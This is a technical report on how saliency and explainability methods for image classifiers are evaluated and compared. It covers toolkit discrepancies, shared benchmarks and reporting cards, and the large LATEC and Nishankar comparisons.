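Yang and colleagues let each family of methods explain the output that suited it. This shows each method at its best, but some of the difference between families may come from the output. To compare the methods themselves, evaluators should have all of them explain the same output, as Xie and Al-Moubayed did for each of their classifiers. Running every method on both outputs would also show how much the choice of output matters. Aksoy used probabilities for LIME and logits for the other methods, so part of the gap between LIME and XRAI could come from this mismatch.

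### One metric in four implementations

Evaluators often rely on software toolkits, but these have not standardized the tests. *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, a 2023 survey by Le, Nauta and colleagues, examined 17 toolkits with 86 metrics between them and found that even the names were inconsistent. For example, the metric named "Avg-Sensitivity" in Quantus was named "Sensitivity" in Captum.

To see whether toolkits agreed on the results, Le and colleagues chose infidelity, the metric with the most implementations. It comes from Yeh and colleagues and measures how well a map predicts the effect of changing the input. If $I$ is a random change subtracted from the input, infidelity is

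$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top M(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

and a lower value is better. Le and colleagues computed it for three maps of a single handwritten digit, using the original code and three toolkits with their default settings.

| Software | Integrated gradients | Gradient SHAP | Vanilla gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |
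| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |

Le and colleagues attribute the differences to the toolkits' default choices of $I$. All four implementations rank integrated gradients ahead of the vanilla gradient, but comparing scores from different rows can reverse that order. The vanilla gradient's 10.02 in the original code looks hundreds of times better than the 5,735 for integrated gradients in Captum. The size of the gap between methods also varies. The vanilla gradient's infidelity was 216 times that of integrated gradients in Quantus but only 1.3 times in Captum.

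The agreement on order is encouraging, but it comes from one image and three methods, tested with software from 2022. Results from the same toolkit may still not be comparable, because evaluators can change its settings. Nishankar and colleagues, for instance, ran one of Quantus's faithfulness tests with 20 random changes per image instead of the default 100, to save computing time. Le and colleagues recommend that papers report the toolkit, its version and all the settings of each metric.

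### Can a third method bridge two papers?

If one paper shows that method A beats B and another shows that B beats C, it is natural to infer that A beats C. Medical researchers make similar inferences when no trial has compared two drugs directly. In a network meta-analysis, they combine trials that have a treatment in common. If $d_{AB}$ is the average advantage of A over B, the indirect estimate is

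$$d_{AC} = d_{AB} + d_{BC}$$

*The hazards of using hazard ratios from proportional hazard models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions under which such an estimate is valid. These conditions apply fairly directly to saliency methods, provided that both papers used the same test with the same settings.

- The common treatment must be the same in both trials. Here, both papers must have run method B with the same settings, including its baseline or noise level.
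- The trials must be balanced in anything that changes the size of the effect, such as the patients' age. For saliency methods, this includes the model, the images and the output explained.
- The measure of effect must be transitive, which means that the direct and indirect estimates agree when a single trial includes all three treatments. A difference between average scores meets this condition.

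Some widely used measures fail the last condition. Jiang and colleagues simulated a trial of three drugs and compared them by hazard ratio, which measures how much more often an event such as death occurs with one treatment than with another. The risk with drug B changed over time. In the same simulated data, the direct comparison favoured B over A, but the indirect comparison through C favoured A over B.

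Saliency researchers run into this problem if they report the share of images on which one method beats another. Suppose three methods get these scores on three images, where higher is better:

| Image | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

A beats B on two of the three images, and B beats C on two of the three, but C also beats A on two of the three. The first two results therefore don't imply that A beats C, even though the test, model and images are identical. All three methods average 0.6, which correctly shows a tie.

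Testing on more images would not necessarily remove the loop. *Long Run Non-Transitivity of Win Ratio and How to Rule It Out* (Demler and Győrffy-Kerekes, 2026) gives an example in which A beats B 58% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time, however large the sample. Averages cannot form such a loop, because they place every method on a single scale.

Using averages does not solve the problem of balance, however. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM beat SmoothGrad by 1.00 to 0.79 in the box version of the Pointing Game. On EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a cheaper form of attention, SmoothGrad beat the vanilla gradient by 0.92 to 0.66. A reader who found these results in two separate papers would infer that Grad-CAM beats the vanilla gradient. That is true on Swin-B, but on EfficientViT-B2 the vanilla gradient beat Grad-CAM by 0.66 to 0.55. Changing the network changed the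 difference between the methods, which the balance condition rules out.

The method common to both tests offers a partial check, since its scores should match if the set-ups are equivalent. A reader who saw SmoothGrad's scores of 0.79 and 0.92 would have known that something had changed. Matching scores are weaker evidence that the set-ups are equivalent, because two different set-ups can give one method the same score by coincidence and still score other methods differently.

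Comparing A and C through B is therefore useful in only a few cases. If two papers used the same test, settings, model and images, a reader can compare the scores of A and C directly, without B. If the papers differ in any of these, B helps only when the difference shifts every method's average score by the same amount. In all the experiments with replacement values, thresholds, lesion sizes and networks, some changes affected some methods more than others, so an indirect result is better used to decide which direct comparison to run than as a substitute for one.

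## What shared test suites and reporting standards have been proposed?

Comparing two saliency methods directly requires running both on the same test, with the same settings, model and data. Researchers have proposed four kinds of shared resource that could make this easier, though they make different things comparable.

| Resource | What researchers share | What each evaluator still chooses |
|---|---|---|
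| Toolkit | The code of the tests | Models, data, methods and most settings |
| Annotated dataset | Inputs, each with a marked answer | Usually the models, methods and tests |
| Fixed benchmark | Data, trained models, tests and settings | Which methods to enter, and their settings |
| Reporting standard | A format for describing methods or tests | Everything, as long as they write it down |

Two papers that use the same toolkit may share only a test's formula, but if they use the same fixed benchmark, readers can compare their scores directly.

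### Toolkits

A toolkit saves evaluators from programming each test themselves. In *Quantus*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022) counted two tests in the software library Captum, two in AIX360 and one in TorchRay. Their own toolkit, also called Quantus, started with 27. Its page on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, now lists 37: 12 for faithfulness, eight for robustness, seven for localization, four that randomize the model or the class, three for complexity, and three for mathematical properties such as completeness.

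To evaluate a method with Quantus, the user supplies a trained model, inputs, labels and saliency maps. The maps can come from any software, so users can test a new method without changing Quantus. For tests such as Max-Sensitivity, the user also supplies the function that computes the maps, because these tests apply it to altered inputs.

Hedström and colleagues left the settings to the user because they think a suitable evaluation depends on the application, the data and the model. In Pixel Flipping, a relative of the deletion test, the user can replace pixels with black or supply a different rule. The user can also run Max-Sensitivity with 10 samples and again with 20 to see whether the ranking changes.

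Scores can also depend on the version of the toolkit. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*, version 0.3.0 changed the default rule for rescaling maps because the old rule treated positive and negative scores differently. Version 0.6.0 replaced the code for five faithfulness tests with faster code that handles many inputs at once. When the developers compared the new results with the old ones, they found strong agreement in over 90% of cases for tests with a random element. They also warn on PyPI that the researchers who invented the tests have not verified the toolkit's implementations.

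Quantus is still available, but its development seems to have slowed. Version 0.6.0 was still the newest release in October 2026. In December 2025, the page *understandable-machine-intelligence-lab/Quantus* on Good First Issue, a directory of open-source projects, showed that the code had last changed that July. BEExAI is another toolkit for large comparisons, with metrics its developers selected.

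### Annotated datasets

An annotated dataset pairs each input with an answer that a good saliency map should match. *Saliency-Bench* contains eight image datasets with 56,484 images in total.

| Dataset | Task | Images | Source of the marked region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-XAI | Man or woman | 5,000 | Human annotators, for 3,454 images |
| Environment-XAI | Natural or urban scene | 5,000 | Human annotators, for 3,052 images |
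| Disease-XAI | Lung nodule or none | 5,250 | Radiologists |
| Cancer-XAI | Pancreatic tumour or none | 361 | A medical student and a radiologist |
| Security-XAI | Prohibited item in an X-ray, or none | 17,654 | Boxes from security inspectors |
| Pet-XAI | Cats and dogs of 37 breeds | 7,390 | Outline of the animal |
| Action-XAI | 127 kinds of action | 11,511 | Outline of the foreground |
| Object-XAI | 20 kinds of object | 4,318 | Outline of the foreground |

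*Saliency-Bench* also includes a test procedure, which makes it partly a fixed benchmark. It covers six methods (Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, integrated gradients, input × gradient, occlusion and RISE) on two convolutional networks, and the attention map of one vision transformer. Its tests are IoU, the Pointing Game and insertion. All the data are in one format and the loading and scoring software is public, so an evaluator can add a method by computing its maps for the same images.

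The marked regions are usually called "ground truth", but they are less certain than that name suggests. Up to four radiologists marked each lung scan, and a nodule counted if at least half of them agreed on it. For the pets, the animal's outline stands in for a human explanation. That outline is the same whether a network has to tell cats from dogs or recognise one of 37 breeds, although it could probably do the easier task from a much smaller part of the animal. Boggust and colleagues therefore recommend comparing maps with human annotations only when the model is known to rely on the marked features.

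### How synthetic data supply a known answer

With synthetic data, the designer decides which features determine the label, so nobody has to annotate them. But a model trained on the data may rely on other features. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, give an example with four features, A, B, C and D. The label depends only on A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A model could use C and D instead and still be accurate. A saliency map that correctly highlighted C and D would fail a test that checks for A and B.

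To avoid this, Agarwal and colleagues built a generator called SynthGauss, which produces tables of numbers rather than images. It works in three steps:

1. It creates several well-separated clusters of points. Within each cluster, the features are normally distributed and independent of one another.
2. For each cluster $k$, it draws a random mask $m_k$ of zeros and ones and a random set of weights $w_k$. The mask determines which features can affect the label.
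3. It computes the label of each point from the weighted sum of the features that the mask lets through. One option is the sigmoid function $\sigma$, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_i m_{k,i}\, w_{k,i}\, x_i\Big)$$

Suppose a cluster has the mask $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and the weights $(2, 5, -1, 3)$. For the point $(1, 4, 1, 2)$, the sum is $2 - 1 = 1$, which gives $p = 0.73$. Feature 2 has the largest weight and the largest value, but the mask blocks it. The known answer for every point in this cluster is that only features 1 and 3 matter.

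The features are independent within a cluster, so feature 2 carries no information there about features 1 and 3, and a model cannot use it as a substitute for them. Agarwal and colleagues prove that any accurate model trained on such data will follow the masks. Their ready-made dataset has 5,000 points with 20 features each.

Using the mask also avoids the dispute over how to divide credit. In a linear model, the weight map and the contribution map both assign zero to any feature with zero weight, so a test that checks only which features matter treats the two maps alike.

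However, the answer applies only within a cluster. If integrated gradients uses a baseline of zeros, its path to the input may start outside the cluster, where other features matter. Feature 2 can then get credit for helping to place the point in its cluster. A test based on the mask would count this as an error, even though the method correctly measured the difference between the baseline and the input.

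A broader objection is that synthetic data may not represent real data. Agarwal and colleagues raise it against an earlier suite, XAI-Bench, but it also applies to SynthGauss. The proof that its answer is reliable depends on independent features, which make the data unrealistic because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated.

Agarwal and colleagues respond by combining the synthetic dataset with seven real ones, which are more realistic but generally have no known answer. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) still criticises OpenXAI for relying on synthetic data, which seems unfair when seven of its eight datasets are real. Synthetic data are also useful for finding bad methods. A method that misses the relevant features in a simple task with a known answer gives us good reason to distrust it on photographs. Success is weaker evidence, because the method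 might still fail on correlated features.

Two synthetic image datasets, CLEVR-XAI and FunnyBirds, are closer to the usual use of saliency maps. As *Saliency-Bench* describes them, CLEVR-XAI pairs questions about images with masks of the correct regions, and FunnyBirds lets evaluators intervene in the images, for example by generating the same bird without its beak instead of covering the beak with a grey patch. This avoids having to choose a replacement value, which is difficult with photographs. Yang and colleagues instead planted a pattern in existing images, which keeps the surroundings real, but the answer is known only for networks trained for the purpose.

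### Fixed benchmarks

ROAR ("remove and retrain") is an early benchmark built around a single test. Hooker and colleagues introduced it in 2019 to address an ambiguity in deletion tests. If a model's output falls after the evaluator removes some pixels, those pixels may have been important, or the altered image may look unlike anything the model has seen. Sarpong and Commey credit Hooker and colleagues with showing that this unfamiliarity alone can explain an apparently good faithfulness score.

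ROAR makes the altered images familiar by training a new network on them:

1. Train a classifier and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the highest-scoring ones, with an uninformative value such as the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
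5. Repeat with larger shares of pixels, and do the same for every other method and for a random ranking.

A larger fall in accuracy is better, because it means the method found pixels whose information the new network could not replace. A method that does no better than the random ranking has not found such pixels. But the new network is not the one that the maps explain. Suppose a bird's beak and its wing each reveal the species, and the original network used only the beak. A correct map highlights the beak, but once the beak is removed, the new network can learn to use the wing, and its accuracy hardly falls. ROAR therefore measures how much information the highlighted pixels hold about the class, which can differ from how much the original network relied on them. It also requires new training for every method, which takes a lot of computation.

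OpenXAI standardizes much more. It has eight datasets, each with a trained neural network and a trained logistic regression model. The real datasets cover areas such as credit, criminal justice and health, and range from 768 to 102,209 records. Agarwal and colleagues included six methods (LIME, SHAP, vanilla gradient, input × gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients) and a control that assigns scores at random. They report 11 metrics for faithfulness, stability and fairness, where fairness means that the maps are about equally faithful or stable for majority and minority groups. A conference abstract for *OpenXAI* gives the number of metrics as 22, so anyone citing OpenXAI results should say which version they used.

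To add a method to OpenXAI, a developer writes a function that returns the method's scores, runs it through the suite, and asks the maintainers to include it. The 2022 abstract describes OpenXAI's public leaderboards as the first for explanation methods. A leaderboard lets developers compare a new method with older ones without rerunning the older ones.

A test suite that standardizes every part of the evaluation also standardizes any bias in its tests. For the logistic regression models, OpenXAI takes the model's coefficients as the correct answer. Its feature agreement metric is the share of the top $K$ features that the map and the answer have in common. In the linear example with weights $(4, 3, 2, 1)$ and contributions $(4, 6, 8, 3)$, the top two features are 1 and 2 by weight, but 3 and 2 by contribution. With $K = 2$, the weight map therefore scores 1 and the contribution map scores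 0.5, even though the contribution map gets the best possible deletion score when features are replaced with zeros.

The vanilla gradient of a logistic regression model is proportional to its coefficients, so it ranks the features perfectly on this metric by construction. Input × gradient can lose points only because it measures something else. Scores on the benchmark are comparable, but they depend on its definition of importance.

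The first release of OpenXAI covers only tabular data. Agarwal and colleagues consider its methods and metrics general enough for other kinds of data, but the methods that score best on tabular data may not score best on images. M4, a 2023 benchmark, covers images and text. Seth and Sankarapu point out that it tests faithfulness but not robustness. LATEC and the comparison by Nishankar and colleagues also apply a fixed set of tests to many methods.

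### Reporting standards

A reporting standard helps readers tell whether existing scores are comparable and gives later evaluators the details they need to repeat a test, but it doesn't produce new scores.

Boggust and colleagues proposed the saliency card, which describes one method by ten attributes. Five concern how the method works: whether it always gives the same map, how much its settings matter, whether it needs access to the model's internals, how much computing it takes, and how easy its scores are to understand. The other five summarise test results, grouped as in the grid of 33 tests. Anyone can fill in the template from the public repository and submit it, or submit results for a method that already has a card. The format makes gaps easy to see, but the results on a card can still come from papers that used different models and settings.

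Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose a card for tests instead. They reviewed 11 surveys published between 2021 and 2025 and found that researchers often introduce metrics without saying which property they measure or under what conditions the results are valid. Their XAI Evaluation Card has 12 fields in four sections:

- **Identity:** the metric's name, the property it measures, and whether it relies on a technical proxy, ordinary users or experts at work.
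- **Scope:** the models and data for which the results hold, and the metric's assumptions.
- **Validation:** available code, evidence that the metric works, known failures, and ways in which a method could get a good score without being better.
- **Relationships:** how the metric relates to others, what to do if they disagree, and when not to use it.

The template's field for how a method could earn an undeserved good score is unusual and useful. In a sample card for deletion, Gipiškis and Kurasova warn that a method could score well by choosing pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural. But the template has no field for whether a high or a low score is better. The sample card treats a high deletion score as good, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues prefer a low one, so a reader who relied on the card could rank the methods backwards.

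The sample card also lists zeros, averages and blur as possible replacement values without choosing one. This makes sense for a general description of the metric, but two papers could attach the same card to scores that are not comparable. Each paper would also have to state the settings it used.

Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest adding the card to the checklists that conferences already use, starting with workshops. A language model could fill in simple facts such as the metric's name, while authors would fill in the fields that need judgement. They acknowledge that the card won't show whether "faithfulness" in one paper means the same as "fidelity" in another.

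Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use saliency methods. Three items define the question: the model and the output explained, what counts as a feature, and the baseline. Four describe the method: how it treats missing features, its path or sampling scheme, the mathematical properties it satisfies, and its approximations and random seeds. The last three concern the evidence: a randomization check, at least one metric of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known weaknesses that might apply.

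Their example for integrated gradients shows how short such a report can be. It specifies a ResNet-50, the raw score of the predicted class, a blurred baseline and 200 steps along the path, with an error below 1% relative to 2,000 steps. It also gives a Max-Sensitivity of 0.18 at a radius of 0.02 and an insertion score of 0.74. Another researcher could come close to reproducing the maps from this description, but not the insertion score, because the example omits the replacement value, the number of pixels added per step and the number of images.

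The checklist also lets authors choose their faithfulness metric, so one paper could report infidelity and another insertion, and both would comply without having a test in common. Requiring one specific test with specified settings would make results easier to compare, though it would need wider agreement. Sarpong and Commey present their checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

*OpenHEXAI* (2024) offers a card for documenting the design, execution and analysis of user studies. The "explainability card" in *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) combines a description of a method with its test results and is meant partly for regulators.

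### Language models and other kinds of data

For text, shared suites mainly cover classification, where a model has one output to explain. Version 0.6.0 of Quantus added initial support for text classifiers from Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing models. ERASER, an older benchmark, supplies texts in which people have marked the passages that justify a label. Seth and Sankarapu also describe two text toolkits: Ferret, which covers methods such as SHAP and LIME, and Inseq, which handles models that generate sequences.

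Attributions for generated text are harder to evaluate, and Sarpong and Commey call attribution for large language models largely an open problem. When a model writes a paragraph, the evaluator could choose to explain the probability of one token, the probability of the whole paragraph, or whether the answer is correct. The features could be tokens, sentences or whole documents, and scores for one cannot be compared directly with scores for another. Sampling also complicates evaluation because the same prompt can lead to different answers.

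Without a common suite, researchers still build their own tests. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) introduces a method that scores the sentences of a prompt. It also introduces two benchmark settings, because open-ended text has no known answer. One uses HC3, a collection of questions and answers on subjects such as medicine and law. To include older methods that score tokens, the evaluation sums the token scores in each sentence. This can favour long sentences, and another paper could reasonably average the scores instead, which might change the ranking.

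*DATE-LM* (Jiao, 2025) evaluates methods that trace a language model's output back to its training data. It provides three tasks and a public leaderboard, but it cannot be used to evaluate saliency methods for prompts, which trace an output to parts of the prompt instead.

Shared tests and standards are even scarcer for models that combine several kinds of data. Seth and Sankarapu note that most explanation methods handle only one kind at a time. Grad-CAM, for instance, does not show how the text contributed to the output of a model that reads both images and text. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of such models, found that the variety of evaluation practices was still a major obstacle to standard metrics. Researchers in this area do not yet share tests, but they have begun to share a vocabulary, since the review borrows the six categories of tests from Quantus.

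### Filling the grid or testing one's own model

Boggust and colleagues suggest making the existing record more useful by running the missing evaluations or designing suites that report each method's results on existing tests.

Filling in only the missing results takes fewer runs than testing every method on a shared suite. XRAI, for example, would need 15 results to fill its empty cells for input sensitivity. But those tests come from different papers, so the evaluator would have to recreate each paper's model, data and settings before comparing XRAI with the methods tested there. Running all 25 methods on the same 15 tests would require 375 results, some replacing existing ones. All 300 pairs of methods would then be comparable on input sensitivity, provided that every method could run on the chosen models.

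*Compare-xAI*, by Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, combines existing functional tests into one interactive benchmark. Each test checks whether a method behaves as expected in a specific situation. Since other researchers have already designed the tests, most of the work is in making them run under common conditions.

Some of the users Boggust and colleagues interviewed imagined a suite that would take a user's model and data, run the tests and produce a customized saliency card. One developer of saliency methods said of their own use case, "I want to see the metrics on that specific use case."

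The ranking of methods can change with the model and the images, so a hospital choosing a method for its own X-ray classifier would learn more from a test on that classifier than from a leaderboard based on photographs of pets. The hospital could compare the methods it tested, but its scores would not be directly comparable with those of a hospital with a different model.

Much of the software for such a suite already exists. Quantus has a function that takes a model, a batch of data, a list of methods and a list of tests, and returns the average scores. The user still has to choose the settings, and localization tests also require someone to mark the relevant regions. If everyone applied the same published list of tests and settings to their own models, users would not have to choose the settings themselves. Researchers could also check whether the same method tends to score best on different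 models, which is difficult if every user chooses different settings.

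## What happens when many methods take the same tests?

Two large comparisons come close to covering every combination of method and test. For LATEC, Klein and colleagues evaluated 17 saliency methods with 20 metrics in 2024. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published results for 13 methods on eight image classifiers. No method led everywhere in either comparison, but the two teams drew opposite conclusions about whether a ranking from one network applies to another.

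### How LATEC reaches 7,560 combinations

Klein and colleagues covered images, volumes (three-dimensional medical scans) and point clouds. For each kind of data they chose three datasets and three networks, two of which they class as convolutional and one as a transformer. The image datasets were ImageNet photographs, retina scans and remote-sensing pictures, and the image networks were ResNet-50, EfficientNet-b0 and the transformer DeiT. Eleven of the 20 metrics test faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity.

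The three attention-based methods run only on the transformers. The three class activation methods are missing for point clouds because adapting them was too difficult.

| Data | Methods on each convolutional network | Methods on the transformer | Method–network pairs | Combinations (× 3 datasets × 20 metrics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 14 | 17 | 14 + 14 + 17 = 45 | 2,700 |
| Volumes | 14 | 17 | 14 + 14 + 17 = 45 | 2,700 |
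| Point clouds | 11 | 14 | 11 + 11 + 14 = 36 | 2,160 |

Integrated gradients therefore has 540 cells, Grad-CAM has 360 and attention rollout has 180. If all 17 methods ran on every network, the grid would have 9,180 cells. LATEC fills 82% of them.

### From scores to ranks

The 20 metrics have different units, and some have no upper limit, so Klein and colleagues compare ranks instead of scores. They proceed as follows for each kind of data:

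1. Score every method on the same 50 inputs per dataset, and rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. Take the median of the 50 scores for each combination of method, metric, network and dataset.
3. Average each method's medians over the networks and datasets, separately for each metric.
4. Rank the methods on each metric, with 1 as the best.
5. For each criterion, report the mean, the median and the standard deviation of a method's ranks.

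Ranks make a correlation comparable with a distance, but they hide the size of the gap between two methods. The text and the flow chart also describe the rescaling in step 1 differently. In the text, scores are rescaled per metric and dataset, which preserves the differences between methods. The flow chart shows a separate rescaling for every combination, so a method with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and another with 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would both end up with a median of 0.5. The text's version is more plausible, but anyone adding a method to LATEC would need to check which one the code uses.

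### Which methods led

Several of the leading methods appear in this report for the first time. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. DeepLIFT uses differences from a reference input, and DeepLIFT SHAP combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values. LRP Attention uses relevance to filter a transformer's attention weights, then combines the layers as rollout does.

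| Data | Criterion | Best method (average rank) | Place of Expected Gradients (average rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Faithfulness | DeepLIFT SHAP (4.8) | 2nd of 17 (5.9) |
| Images | Robustness | Expected Gradients (4.2) | 1st of 17 (4.2) |
| Images | Complexity | LRP (1.0) | 17th of 17 (17.0) |
| Volumes | Faithfulness | Input × gradient (5.8) | 4th of 17 (7.0) |
| Volumes | Robustness | Attention rollout (5.0) | 2nd of 17 (5.3) |
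| Volumes | Complexity | LRP (1.7) | 7th of 17 (7.0) |
| Point clouds | Faithfulness | LIME (5.2) | Joint 8th of 14 (8.0) |
| Point clouds | Robustness | LRP Attention (2.8) | 8th of 14 (7.5) |
| Point clouds | Complexity | DeepLIFT (1.3) | 11th of 14 (10.3) |

Eight different methods lead the nine rankings. Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice in many situations, especially when a baseline is hard to choose, and write that it ranks consistently near the top for faithfulness and robustness. That holds for images and volumes, but on point clouds the method ranked in the middle. It also came last for complexity on images, though they distrust this criterion because all three of its metrics treat each pixel separately and ignore whether highlighted pixels form a compact region.

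Expected Gradients' first place for robustness on images depends heavily on three closely related metrics, which measure how much a map changes relative to changes in the input, the network's internal values or its output. It ranked first on all three, but ninth, seventh and sixth on the other robustness metrics. If we count the three related metrics as one, its average rank worsens from 4.2 to 5.8, but it still leads Guided Backpropagation, which averages 6.3.

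In the faithfulness ranking for volumes, three metrics with quite different formulas (Faithfulness Correlation, Faithfulness Estimate and Monotonicity Correlation) rank the 17 methods in exactly the same order. Their rankings differ on images and point clouds. Much of the shared order matches the order in which the paper lists the methods, so it may come from tied or invalid scores. Without these three metrics, DeepLIFT would lead with an average rank of 5.0, Expected Gradients would rise to second with 5.5, and LRP Attention would fall from second to ninth.

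LIME ranked first for faithfulness on point clouds and last on images. Klein and colleagues advise against using LIME or the related Kernel SHAP on high-dimensional data. But by their listed settings, both methods used only 10 altered versions of each input. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, LIME had to score 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and 10 observations are far too few to estimate 196 coefficients well. This may explain part of LIME's poor result on images, but not all of the difference between the two kinds of data, because LIME also had only 10 versions of each 1,024-point cloud and still ranked first there.

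### How the choice of metrics picks the winner

In the image results, LRP Attention's rank among the 17 methods depends heavily on which faithfulness metrics a researcher picks. The table shows its rank on each metric, along with the ranks of Expected Gradients and occlusion.

| Metric | What the evaluator does | LRP Attention | Expected Gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Flipping | Replaces pixels in order of saliency and tracks the output | 1 | 4 | 16 |
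| Region Perturbation | Does the same with whole patches | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| ROAD | Replaces the top pixels with noisy estimates from their surroundings and tracks accuracy | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Insertion | Adds the top pixels to a blurred image | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | Correlates saliency scores with the drops in output | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Deletion | Removes the top pixels | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Infidelity | Predicts the effect of random changes from the map | 6 | 11 | 14 |
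| Monotonicity Correlation | Correlates the size of the scores with the uncertainty of the output | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Replaces random sets of pixels and correlates their saliency with the output | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| IROF | Removes image segments in order of average saliency | 16 | 9 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | Checks whether images with similar maps get the same prediction | 17 | 11 | 10 |
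| Average | | 7.5 | 5.9 | 9.3 |

A paper that used only Pixel Flipping, Region Perturbation and ROAD would rank LRP Attention as the most faithful of the 17 methods, while one that used only Faithfulness Correlation, IROF and Sufficiency would rank it at or near the bottom. Both papers would have used three established metrics, more than most earlier studies used for one criterion. Across all 11 metrics, LRP Attention ties for fifth.

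LRP Attention's average rank doesn't show how much the metrics disagree about it, which is why Klein and colleagues also report the standard deviation of the ranks. If each metric had assigned a random rank from 1 to 17, the expected standard deviation would be $\sqrt{(17^2-1)/12} = 4.9$. For LRP Attention it is 6.0, so the metrics disagreed about it more than random ranks typically would.

Part of the swing may come from the network rather than the metrics. LRP Attention runs only on the transformer, while the averages for most other methods cover three networks. If a metric generally gives higher scores on the transformer, every attention method will have an advantage on that metric. The results are consistent with this, since the three attention methods fill the last three places on both Faithfulness Correlation and IROF. Occlusion is a cleaner example because it ran on all three networks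 and still ranked second on Faithfulness Correlation and 16th on Pixel Flipping.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the metrics work. Region Perturbation closely resembles occlusion because both remove patches. Klein and colleagues found that this metric favours occlusion even when the two use patches of different sizes. Occlusion does badly on metrics that remove a few pixels at a time, because it gives whole areas similar scores.

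Metrics that work alike, such as Pixel Flipping, insertion and deletion, also tend to produce similar rankings. ROAD and Monotonicity Correlation, which were meant to correct weaknesses in older metrics, correlated negatively with those metrics. A study that used only pixel-removal metrics could therefore report strong agreement that would disappear once it included ROAD. An average over 11 metrics has a milder version of this problem, because a group of similar metrics influences it more than a single metric that works differently.

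### How often do the metrics agree?

Klein and colleagues measured agreement more formally with Levene's test, which compares the variances of two sets of numbers. For a given method, network and dataset, they tested whether the ranks the method received from one criterion's metrics varied less than random ranks, at the 0.1 significance level. For images, they ran the test nine times per criterion on each of the 14 methods that work with every network.

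On average, the metrics agreed significantly more than random rankings would in 44% of the tests for faithfulness, 40% for robustness and 100% for complexity. The faithfulness metrics agreed about Expected Gradients in every test, about occlusion in none, and about LRP Attention in 17%. The LRP Attention tests used only transformer rankings, so the metrics disagree about this method even when every method runs on the same network.

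A set of six or 11 ranks is too small to reveal modest agreement, so a failed test does not show that the ranks are random. Ranks that pass may still be wrong. The three complexity metrics always agreed, but Klein and colleagues distrust them most. Agreement is also easier at the ends of the scale, where ranks can vary in only one direction. The faithfulness metrics agreed about Kernel SHAP in 78% of the tests, mostly by ranking it poorly.

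Changing the network or dataset does not make the metrics agree. For image faithfulness, the average standard deviation of a method's ranks stayed between 3.25 and 3.45 across the three networks and three datasets. Choosing a standard network would therefore not resolve the disagreement.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Nishankar and colleagues used fewer metrics but a wider range of networks. Their eight classifiers were one convolutional network (ResNet-50), one plain vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and six newer designs (Swin-B, PVT-v2, MaxViT, MobileViT and two sizes of EfficientViT). They ran the 13 methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five main tests: the box version of the Pointing Game, Max-Sensitivity, sparseness, Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate. Eleven methods ran on every network, but the two attention-based ones ran only on ViT-B/16, so 90 of the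 104 method–network pairs have results.

Grad-CAM's localization accuracy dropped sharply on EfficientViT. Attention in a standard transformer computes a separate weight for each pair of tokens, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. EfficientViT uses linear attention, where computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

| Network | Grad-CAM, Pointing Game (chance 0.61) | Grad-CAM, share of map on object (chance 0.18) |
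|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| MaxViT | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| MobileViT | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 |

On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM came last of the 11 methods in the Pointing Game. The network evidently responds to the object, because SmoothGrad scored 0.92 on the same test, as did its variant VarGrad, which uses the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that linear attention spreads information across the whole image, leaving the final feature maps too flat for Grad-CAM to locate anything. In 20 images, these maps varied about half as much from place to place as those of Swin-B (standard deviation divided by mean of 0.29, against 0.56). That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since both affected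 networks belong to one family.

The collapse does not appear in every test. Grad-CAM ranked third of 11 on Faithfulness Estimate for both EfficientViT networks. A paper that measured only faithfulness could have recommended Grad-CAM for the networks where its localization was worst.

Some of the results may also come from far fewer images than the stated 1,000. On five of the eight networks (PVT-v2, MaxViT, MobileViT and both EfficientViTs), 53 of the 55 Pointing Game scores are even hundredths, such as 0.90 and 0.92. A sample of 50 would produce scores in steps of 0.02, but with 1,000 images about half should be odd hundredths. The gap between 0.55 and 0.92 would be well beyond sampling error even with 50 images, but small differences on these networks deserve little weight.

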